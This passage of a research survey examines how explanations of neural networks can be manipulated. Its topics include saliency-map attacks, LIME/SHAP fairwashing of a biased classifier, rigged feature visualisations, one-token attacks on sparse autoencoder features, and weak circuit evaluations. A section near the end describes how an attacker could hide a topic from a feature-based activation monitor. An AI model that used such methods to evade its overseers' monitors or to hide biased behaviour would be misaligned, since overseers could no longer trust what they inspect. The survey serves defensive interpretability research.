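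Larger models are even harder to analyze. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers chose which circuits to examine by hand, partly because those circuits looked simple. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers have made some progress on models in everyday use, though. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break a line of text, and found "visual illusions" that disrupt the count.

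## What does it mean when an attack changes the explanation but not the prediction?

Most of the attacks described so far make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can also keep the answer the same and change only the explanation. If a doctor uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, an attack that moves the highlighted area could do harm even though the diagnosis stays correct. Attackers can do this by altering the input, which changes one explanation at a time, or by altering the model, which can change all of its explanations. An outsider may be able to alter an image, but usually only the developer can alter the model's weights.

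### Moving a saliency map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label}$$

where $I$ is the attribution map and $D$ measures how much it has changed. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a region of the attacker's choice. With the third, they moved the bright area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the label remained "trailer truck".

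They tested the first two attacks on 512 photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, labelled correctly. Both disrupted the maps far more than random noise did, and integrated gradients was the hardest attribution method to manipulate. But random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 still left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The exact ranking of pixels was therefore unreliable even without an attacker. The noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, and only an attack made the general location of the bright area unreliable.

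They also attacked explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction. On average, only two of the top five images remained after the attack. In one case, the list for a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a picture of their choice. If $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the chosen picture and $g$ the network's output, the attack minimises

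$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2$$

The second term keeps the output nearly constant, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its saliency map matched a cat's, and made another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 images for each of six attribution methods. Every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The attack worked about as well on three other networks.

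### How the gradient can turn while the output stays the same

A function of two inputs is enough to show how this happens:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\frac{a}{k}\sin(k\,x_2),\qquad a=3,\quad k=100$$

The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and $3\cos(100\,x_2)$ for $x_2$. The gradient for $x_2$ is +3 at $x_2=0$ and −3 at $x_2=\pi/100$ (about 0.031). The sine is zero at both points, so $f$ has not changed. According to the gradient, $x_2$ raises the output three times as strongly as $x_1$ does at the first point and lowers it just as strongly at the second, yet the sine term never exceeds 0.03 in size.

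A larger $k$ makes the wave lower and narrower without making it less steep, so the output can be almost flat while its gradient swings over tiny distances. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the second derivative reaches $ak=300$. Ghorbani and colleagues measured which direction changes the map fastest and which changes the prediction fastest. They describe the two as orthogonal, which helps explain how an attack can change the map without changing the prediction.

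Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. All the inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, then

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance between the two points along the surface. In the example, the surface is a wavy line with a maximum curvature of 300, and the distance along it is about 0.07. The bound is therefore 21, although two arrows of length one can never differ by more than 2. So the theorem offers protection only when the curvature is low.

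Networks that replace negative numbers with zero compute functions made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the gradient of such a network is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges, while the output changes without jumping. For instance, the function $|x|$ has the same value at −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope is −1 at the first point and +1 at the second.

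### Hiding a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, altered the model instead. Like LIME, SHAP fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs, but it weights those inputs so that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average one. Many altered inputs look nothing like real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this with a classifier of the form

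$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is biased and $\psi$ is harmless. In one experiment, $f$ labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise, while $\psi$ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. A separate classifier learned to distinguish real records from altered ones.

The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important one. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as $f$ on real records.

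| Data | Hidden attribute | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME always agreed with $f$. Those built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real records as altered ones, so their explanations showed less bias partly because their decisions were less biased. LIME and SHAP can't show that a model is unbiased, but in all these experiments an auditor could have found the bias by comparing the decisions for real people of different races or genders.

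*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that two models can give the same outputs on real data but have very different gradients. For example, if the input features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data, the functions $x_1$ and $-9x_1+10x_2$ give the same output on that data, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-9, 10)$.

### Fake feature visualisations

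Feature visualisation has a similar weakness, because synthesised images look unlike photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1. One part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthesised images, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the original neuron's activation for photographs and a different neuron's activation for synthesised images. If the original neuron detects feathers and the other detects doughnuts, anyone who visualises the feather neuron sees doughnuts. Doing this to every neuron in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

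An inspector could notice the extra circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the existing weights. The visualisation starts from random noise, and they retrained the network so that the gradient points towards a chosen picture everywhere between the noise and that picture. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the starting distance. A second part of the training loss kept the activations on ordinary images close to their original values.

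On small networks, the visualisation reproduced the chosen picture almost perfectly. On ResNet-50, it showed a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but did not reproduce the picture's composition. Bareeva and colleagues also fooled a version of CLIP, and they propose a way to recover what a manipulated neuron really detects.

Geirhos and colleagues then checked an unmanipulated network, InceptionV1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for visualisations and photographs of the same class differed about as much as those for photographs of two unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

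Geirhos and colleagues also proved that nobody can reliably predict a neuron's response to other inputs from only the inputs that activate it most and least. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, $x^{100}$ and $x^{1/100}$ both have their minimum of 0 at 0 and their maximum of 1 at 1, but at $x=0.5$ the first is almost 0 and the second is 0.993. This is a worst-case result, and researchers usually look at real images as well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

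### Is the method or the model at fault?

When a network gives two nearly identical images the same label but their explanations differ, Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the explanation method. They argue that a saliency map is a local measure, so if the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs, the maps should differ too.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests of attribution methods partly measure how well the network was trained. One such test ranked integrated gradients last for stability on a well-trained classifier of small photographs, but fourth on a badly trained one. Their alternative test compares explanations only for inputs to which the network gives a similar logit, and it ranked the methods in the same order on both classifiers.

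This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In the worked example, the two points have identical outputs and both gradients are exactly right, yet under their test the difference would count against the gradient method. Their definition of "similar" was also loose. In their illustrated examples, the logit could differ by as much as 5, which would multiply the odds of that label against any other by about 150 if the other logits stayed the same.

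A better way to decide is to test, at each input, the claim that someone draws from the explanation. At $x_2=0.031$, raising $x_2$ by 0.001 lowers $f$ by 0.003, which matches the gradient. If the claim is about tiny changes, the method is right and the function is fragile. But if someone reads the map as showing that $x_2$ matters three times as much as $x_1$ in general, the map is misleading, because raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $f$ by 1, and no change in $x_2$ changes $f$ by nearly as much. On an attacked photograph of a truck, a researcher could make tiny changes to the cloud and then cover it completely. If only the tiny changes affect the output much, the map is correct as a measure of sensitivity but wrong as an account of what the network relies on.

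The same reasoning applies when someone has modified the model. LIME correctly shows that Slack and colleagues' classifier ignores race on the altered records LIME generates, but an auditor wants to know about real records. A doughnut picture does activate the manipulated feather neuron, but it doesn't show how the neuron responds to photographs. In these cases, the explanation is accurate for the inputs the method uses, but the developer has made the model behave differently on the inputs the user cares about.

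### What smoothing repairs and what it hides

One remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reduces the average gradient for $x_2$ from 3 to about 0.03. The attack can then only move it from +0.03 to −0.03, which is negligible next to the gradient of 1 for $x_1$.

Dombrowski and colleagues got a similar effect with less computation by replacing the network's kinked activation functions with smooth ones when computing the map. Both methods recovered the original maps from manipulated images and were substantially harder to fool, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that smoothing makes explanations more stable and, under certain assumptions, more faithful.

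However, a smoothed map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. In the example, it doesn't show that an attacker limited to changes of 0.001 gains three times as much from $x_2$ as from $x_1$. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but the least faithful. Stability is also easy to achieve without explaining anything, because the most stable explanation is one that never changes, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out.

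Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, estimated how much smoothing hides by comparing the amount of fine detail in maps. In a network with sharp edges, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. When they trained the network with smooth curves from the start, the plain gradient scored 0.202 and the gap was only 0.005. Smoothing the network itself gave a cleaner map with almost nothing hidden, which suggests that much of the noise came from the network. However, the measure cannot distinguish between maps that have the same amount of detail in different places.

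### Does the problem persist in current models?

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked maps of how closely CLIP matches each patch of a picture to a caption. In one example, they shifted the map from a bench towards the background while CLIP still predicted "bench". Across three versions of CLIP and three datasets, no probability changed by more than 0.004. They measured the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.87.

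An overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches stayed the same, and 0.87 means about 93%, so the maps changed less than these figures suggest. The weakness may also lie more in the explanation method here than it does in the gradient attacks. CLIP's prediction comes from the class token, while the map comes from the patch vectors, so an attacker can change one with little effect on the other. This fits earlier research, reported in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021), that attributes such attacks to a gap between predictions and explanations.

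The same question arises for language models, including about the labels on sparse autoencoder features. Some recent evidence concerns random changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding slight noise to its attention weights. The average correlation between the variants' rankings of the words in a sentence was 0.637, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that, on the larger model Phi-3 medium, its method's scores were more stable than those of the alternatives under small changes and when a sentence switched between active and passive. Neither result shows how well the scores would withstand a deliberate attack.

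## Do the labels on sparse autoencoder features hold up under adversarial inputs?

Researchers have also attacked sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features people interpret by reading their labels. Suppose a feature labelled "company profits" is active on a headline about a shop's earnings. If replacing an unimportant word switches the feature off, the labels of the active features no longer describe the headline correctly. The label may also have been wrong from the start, because whoever wrote it saw only a few of the texts that activate the feature. Researchers check for instability by altering a text slightly and comparing the active features before and after. They check a label by writing new texts that fit it and measuring whether the feature activates.

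### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, counted an SAE as robust if similar texts activate similar features and unrelated texts activate different ones. They measured how far apart two texts are by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. To compare the features, they listed the $k$ most active ones for each text and calculated the share that the two lists have in common:

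$$\text{overlap}(z,z')=\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the SAE's codes for the two texts, and $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in $z$. An untargeted attack on a text $x$ looks for a version $x'$, at most one edit away, that has as few of these features as possible in common with the original:

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{overlap}\big(z(x),z(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le 1$$

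A targeted attack starts with $x$ and an unrelated text, and looks for the version of $x$ that shares the most features with that text.

The overlap is a count and has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues took the gradient of a smooth substitute, the similarity between the two texts' feature strengths before the SAE sets most of them to zero. They used this gradient to choose a few hundred possible replacement tokens for a given position. Their program tried a random sample of these, measured the true overlap for each, kept the best one and repeated. It attacked every position in the text separately, and also tried adding a token at the end. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and recorded the SAE features at the last token, where the model should be representing the topic.

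The table shows four effective attacks on news headlines and film reviews. The last two are targeted, one at a sports headline and the other at an unfavourable review.

| Original text | Change | Overlap measured with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Depot" to "UITableView" | the original | 100% | 23.8% |
| "blanchett 's performance confirms her power once again" | "again" to "adaptiveStyles" | the original | 100% | 18.3% |
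| "Federated sales decline in August" | "sales" to "defenses" | "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| "a subtle and well-crafted (for the most part) chiller" | opening bracket to "atividade" | "and the lesson, in the end, is nothing new" | 29.2% | 67.3% |

These examples were selected, but the average results are nearly as strong. In the main experiment, on Google's Gemma 2 9B, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30% and nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. Li and colleagues found similar trends in Meta's Llama 3 8B and on the other datasets, including the headlines and reviews. Attacks fitted to one model also worked on others, though less well.

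They could often control a single feature too. In one headline, "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", replacing "bounce" with "estate" moved a chosen feature from 9,715th place to ninth. Overall, they could switch more than 60% of the features they chose, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They could not activate the features that had been least active on the original text. Some of these are probably dead features, which never activate on any input.

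They also attacked features with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with labels and example texts. One of these features is active on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It was strongly active at "hurled" in a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and hurled a radio against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the feature off at "hurled".

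### How small is a one-token change?

A one-token change is small by edit distance, but it can change the meaning considerably. "Federated defenses decline in August" is not about sales, and a headline containing the programming term "UITableView" is no longer an ordinary one. Features that reflect this change are not necessarily wrong. Li and colleagues assume that edit distance is roughly proportional to the difference in meaning, which is doubtful for headlines of five to ten tokens, where one token is at least a tenth of the text.

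A separate experiment avoids most of this problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym, without trying to fool the SAE. On average, the list of features for each new version overlapped with the original list by only 66% to 73%, depending on the SAE. But the synonyms never switched any of the individual features the researchers tracked, which were the most and least active on each text. So swapping in a synonym replaces about a third of the list but seems to leave the strongest features active. Someone who reads only the first few labels would be misled much less often by a synonym than by a deliberate attack.

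### Did the model's own activations change?

Li and colleagues conclude that their attacks alter the SAE's features without notably affecting the model's activations. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on the activations, one to detect business headlines and another to detect positive reviews, and applied them to 600 altered texts for each combination of model and dataset. The table shows how much more often a classifier missed the property after the attack, in percentage points.

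| Model | Business headlines | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 2.3 |

They also read some of the models' own summaries of the altered texts, and the strange tokens rarely appeared in them.

This is good evidence that the general topic survived the attack, but it doesn't show that the activations barely moved. A linear classifier measures the activations along one direction out of thousands, and they may have moved a long way along the others. If an attack changes the activations from $h$ to $h+\Delta$, the strength of a feature with encoder weights $w$ changes by $w\cdot\Delta$ before the SAE removes the weaker features. The size of this change is at most

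$$\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$$

A feature can therefore jump thousands of places only if $\Delta$ is fairly large or if thousands of features started with almost the same strength. Measuring the length of $\Delta$ would help distinguish these explanations, and so help determine whether the model or the method is at fault. The same question arises with saliency maps.

### The worst case among paraphrases

Ladner and Althoff repeated the test with paraphrases in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, using SAEs and transcoders for five families of language model. They took sentences from Wikipedia and, in each, chose a word with many meanings. The models process text from left to right, so only earlier words can affect the activations at the chosen word. Ladner and Althoff altered these earlier words at three levels: replacing one with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms,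 or having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

The overlap score is the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in at least one of them. A score of 0.27 therefore means the lists share eight or nine features, and 0.62 means they share about 15. For three of the models, the table gives the score for the worst layer, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

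| Model | Network | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 (8–9) | 0.05 (2) |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 (16–17) | 0.38 (11) |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 (15) | 0.33 (10) |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 (13) | 0.20 (7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 (14) | 0.33 (10) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 (14) | 0.21 (7) |

Neither kind of network is consistently more stable. GPT-2's transcoder did much better than its SAE, but Gemma 2 2B's did worse.

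These scores come from activations found by optimization, not from actual sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence and took the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which defines a box in the space of activations. They then used projected gradient descent to find the point in the box where the overlap was lowest. The box contains many points that no paraphrase produces. For example, if two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so most of the box may consist of such combinations. A real paraphrase would usually leave more of the list intact than the table suggests.

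### Guarantees for a whole box

An attack finds one bad point but cannot rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated certified bounds, which hold for every point in the box. If coordinate $i$ of the activations can differ from its central value $h_i$ by up to $\varepsilon_i$, the strength of a feature with weights $w$ and bias $b$ must lie between

$$w\cdot h+b-\sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot h+b+\sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon_i$$

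For example, suppose a feature has weights of 1 and −2 on two coordinates, and its strength at the centre is 1. If each coordinate can move by 0.1, the strength stays between 0.7 and 1.3. Their program, a verifier, carries these ranges through the rest of the SAE. Where it can't calculate a range exactly, it uses a wider one, so the result may be pessimistic but is never too optimistic. In the end it gives a number $\delta$ such that

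$$\|h-\text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

The reconstruction is never wrong by more than $\delta$ in any coordinate. For a transcoder, $\delta$ bounds the difference between its output and that of the layer it imitates. The true worst-case error lies between the largest error an attack finds and the bound the verifier proves.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved that the SAE's error was typically below 1, which is about as much as the activations can change under the attacks. The bounds were much larger at later layers. The attacks also caused larger errors there, so the increase can't be due only to overestimates by the verifier.

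Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for GPT-2's layer 6 with an extra penalty on the range of errors possible within each box. This lowered the certified bound on the SAE's error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on unaltered sentences from 74 to 14, while making the reconstruction slightly less accurate. But the new bound is still loose, with a median of about 50. The median box extended only 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate, so the bound is some 70 times as large as the changes caused by the paraphrases.

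### Why only two or three features are certain to survive

The same ranges show which features are certain to stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 others could match its lowest possible strength. For example, if a feature's strength is always at least 4 and 15 others can reach 4 somewhere in the box, the feature can't fall below 16th place. If 30 others can reach 4, the verifier can't guarantee that the feature stays in the top 20, even though those 30 may never all reach 4 at the same point in the box.

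By this test, only two or three of the original top 20 features were certain to remain, even after the retraining. If $s$ features are certain to remain, the guaranteed overlap is

$$\frac{s}{40-s}$$

or between about 0.05 and 0.08. This doesn't mean that the other 17 or 18 features usually disappear. The verifier assumes that every rival could reach its maximum at once, and the box includes activations that no sentence produces. Some SAEs are also harder to verify than others. Llama 3.2 1B's keeps the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features and sets the rest to zero. At layer 1, the verifier couldn't decide whether about 5,300 of these features would be among the 32 after a one-synonym change. After a full rephrasing, it couldn't decide for 131,037 of them.

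Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself probably causes much of the remaining instability. Their retrained SAE follows GPT-2 more closely than the original did, and GPT-2's most likely next word changes for 21% of the one-synonym edits. If an edit changes what GPT-2 computes, an accurate SAE should show different features.

This is a sound objection to treating overlap as a score that should always be high, but 21% is only a rough measure of how much the model changes. The most likely next word can switch from "a" to "the" when the two have nearly equal probabilities and little else has changed, and it can stay the same while the activations change a lot. For the other 79% of edits, the next word gives no sign that the model caused the features to change. Measuring overlap only on edits that hardly change any of the next-word probabilities would be more informative. If the features still changed,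 the SAE would be the more likely cause.

The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, the verifier would have to show that everything one layer can produce falls within the box for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small. (Similar verifiers can provide guarantees about circuits.)

### Testing a label with counterexamples

Even a perfectly stable feature can have the wrong label, because the texts that activate it most may share something the label leaves out. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a Gemma 2 feature whose automatic label referred to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Further tests suggested that the feature responds mainly to informal French, so a single English text about troubleshooting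 would have exposed the mistake.

A counterexample can show that a label is too broad, if the text fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, or too narrow, if the text activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. A language model can easily write texts that fit the label, but texts that activate the feature without fitting the label are much harder to find because they could be about anything.

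*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to test feature labels repeatedly. One model proposes four labels for a feature based on the ten texts that activate it most. The system then writes a test text for each label, measures how strongly the feature responds, and keeps, revises or rejects the label accordingly. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature did not respond to "won't" or "don't" and turned out to detect only "can't".

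Some features have no single meaning that a label could capture. Another feature in the same model is active on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". The words that activate it have little in common except some of their letters, so a label based on "amnesty" alone would suggest a political topic unrelated to the others.

Han and colleagues scored labels in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence succeeds if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's true activations at every token of new texts and those a language model predicts from the label. Across four layers in each of three models, Neuronpedia's labels had an average generative accuracy of 0.30, compared with 0.59 for SAGE's.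 The difference in predictive accuracy was smaller, with 0.64 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.71 for SAGE's. They tested only ten features per layer, so the results for individual layers are uncertain.

The two scores probably differ because narrow labels score well on generative accuracy. Texts generated from a label that names one exact trigger, such as "can't", will nearly always activate the feature. The feature may also be active on many other texts that the label doesn't cover, but generative accuracy doesn't measure this.

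### Training a model to write better labels

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to label a feature from its direction. The model suggests six labels for each feature. Another model writes four texts for each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. Training then makes the first model more likely to write the higher-scoring labels and less likely to write plausible ones with lower scores. After one round, the model suggests new labels for a second.

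The next table shows generative accuracy on 300 new features at one layer of each model. To count, a text had to reach half of the feature's highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia.

| Source of the labels | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
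| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

Activation feedback produced the best labels in all three models. Even with these labels, 42% to 54% of the texts did not activate the feature strongly.

A more lenient test compares five texts that should activate the feature, according to its label, with five that should not. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation, however small the difference. At the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 49.0% of Neuronpedia's default labels passed, compared with 63.3% of GPT-5's and 68.0% of SAEExplainer's.

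GPT-5 described one feature in Llama 3.1 8B as detecting present-tense verbs that end in "-s", but a sentence with several such verbs, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, did not activate it. SAEExplainer's label for the same feature referred to film titles that contain the word "Hates". A sentence with three invented titles of this kind produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value that Neuronpedia had recorded. GPT-5's label fit the original examples, since "hates" is such a verb, but it was much too general.

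Broad labels also make different features hard to tell apart. He and colleagues selected the 10% of feature pairs in the same model whose directions were least similar. Of these pairs, 15.9% had default labels that ranked in the top 10% for similarity of wording. With SAEExplainer's labels, the share fell to 3.7%.

The training may also have made some labels too narrow. When He and colleagues increased the number of suggested labels per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at describing how the model's writing changes when researchers artificially strengthen the feature. He and colleagues conclude that choosing labels for maximum activation sacrifices their broader meaning.

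### Are the refined labels really better?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use a more balanced set of tests. For every proposed label, their system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then ranks the labels by seven measures, such as how well a language model can use each label to tell activating texts from others. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports that the feature is polysemantic. For one feature, the label "coding snippets and equations" and a label about medical research had similar support.

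They report that a refined label ranked above the original for 63.5% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini did the refining, 79.2% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they sound because up to four refined labels were ranked against one original. With four, a refined label would come first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good.

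The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore close to chance. GPT-4o mini's original labels came first 36.6% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. Refinement may still be useful, since the case of the French feature is convincing by itself. But to measure the average benefit, the system would have to choose one refined label in advance and compare it with the original on new texts.

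### Writing texts that activate a feature

It is also possible to start from the feature and search for any text that activates it, as feature visualisation does with images. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to do this. It receives a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$, and its reward is the closest match between $v$ and the original model's activations $h_t(x)$ at any token $t$:

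$$\max_t\ \frac{v\cdot h_t(x)}{\|v\|\,\|h_t(x)\|}$$

Anyone can check the result by running the original model on the texts. The texts are also fluent, unlike a headline with "UITableView" in the middle, so a person can see what they have in common.

Given eight attempts per feature, the method activated 89% of 512 SAE features that were not used in training. For 31%, the best text produced a higher activation than any passage in a collection of ten million tokens. After 64 attempts, 6.5% of the features had still not activated. The method often failed on features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables (29%, compared with 0.1% for topic features).

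Labels based on the synthetic texts were worse than labels based on ordinary ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write labels from each kind of text, then asked a language model to use the labels to predict which new passages would activate the feature. With labels from the synthetic texts, the model correctly accepted only 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% with labels from ordinary texts. It was better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature when it used the synthetic-text labels, so those labels were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the narrowness to a lack of variety in the synthetic texts, because the reward favours the most effective text and does not encourage different ones.

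The synthetic texts may be more useful for testing an existing label than for writing a new one. If a label refers to company profits and the method produces a text about football that strongly activates the feature, the label is incomplete. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, so a lack of variety in the texts matters less for testing. If every synthetic text fits the label, that is weaker evidence for the label than a counterexample is against it, because the method may have found only one of the feature's triggers.

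### Using features in a monitor

An attacker who controls the wording of an input may be able to hide a topic from a monitor that relies on SAE features, or make the monitor report a topic that is absent. Testing labels more thoroughly would correct some mistakes on ordinary texts, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from switching off a correctly labelled feature.

Lindsey (2026) nevertheless writes in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Lindsey explains that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so developers may miss problems if they read only what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore also shifted its attention from explaining networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

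## Do circuits still match the model on worst-case inputs?

Ladner and Althoff tested SAEs on both ordinary changes and the most damaging ones they could find. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how much of the model's average performance remains when they ablate the rest of the model. A circuit can pass this test even if it lacks parts that matter on only a few inputs.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for sentences in which John gives something to Mary matches the model well on average but reproduces few of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 100,000 such sentences, and it scored the wrong name higher in 884 of them. A circuit that always favoured the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of the sentences without explaining any of its mistakes. The real circuit came close to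 this when Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average. It chose the same name as the model in 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit still scores very well on the usual measure, preserving about 96% of the average gap between the two names' logits.

### Measuring the disagreement

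To look for such failures directly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared three published circuits with their models one input at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that a model $M$ and a circuit $C$ give to each possible next word $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_k M(k)\,\ln\frac{M(k)}{C(k)}$$

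Suppose the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. If the circuit gives the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it gives each name 50%, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

If the circuit gives "Mary" 10% and "John" 90%, the divergence is 1.76, and if it gives "Mary" only 0.1%, the divergence is 5.9. Confident mistakes therefore raise the divergence much more than uncertain ones. Even so, the average over all inputs can hide them. If the divergence is 0.1 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest, the mean is only 0.2.

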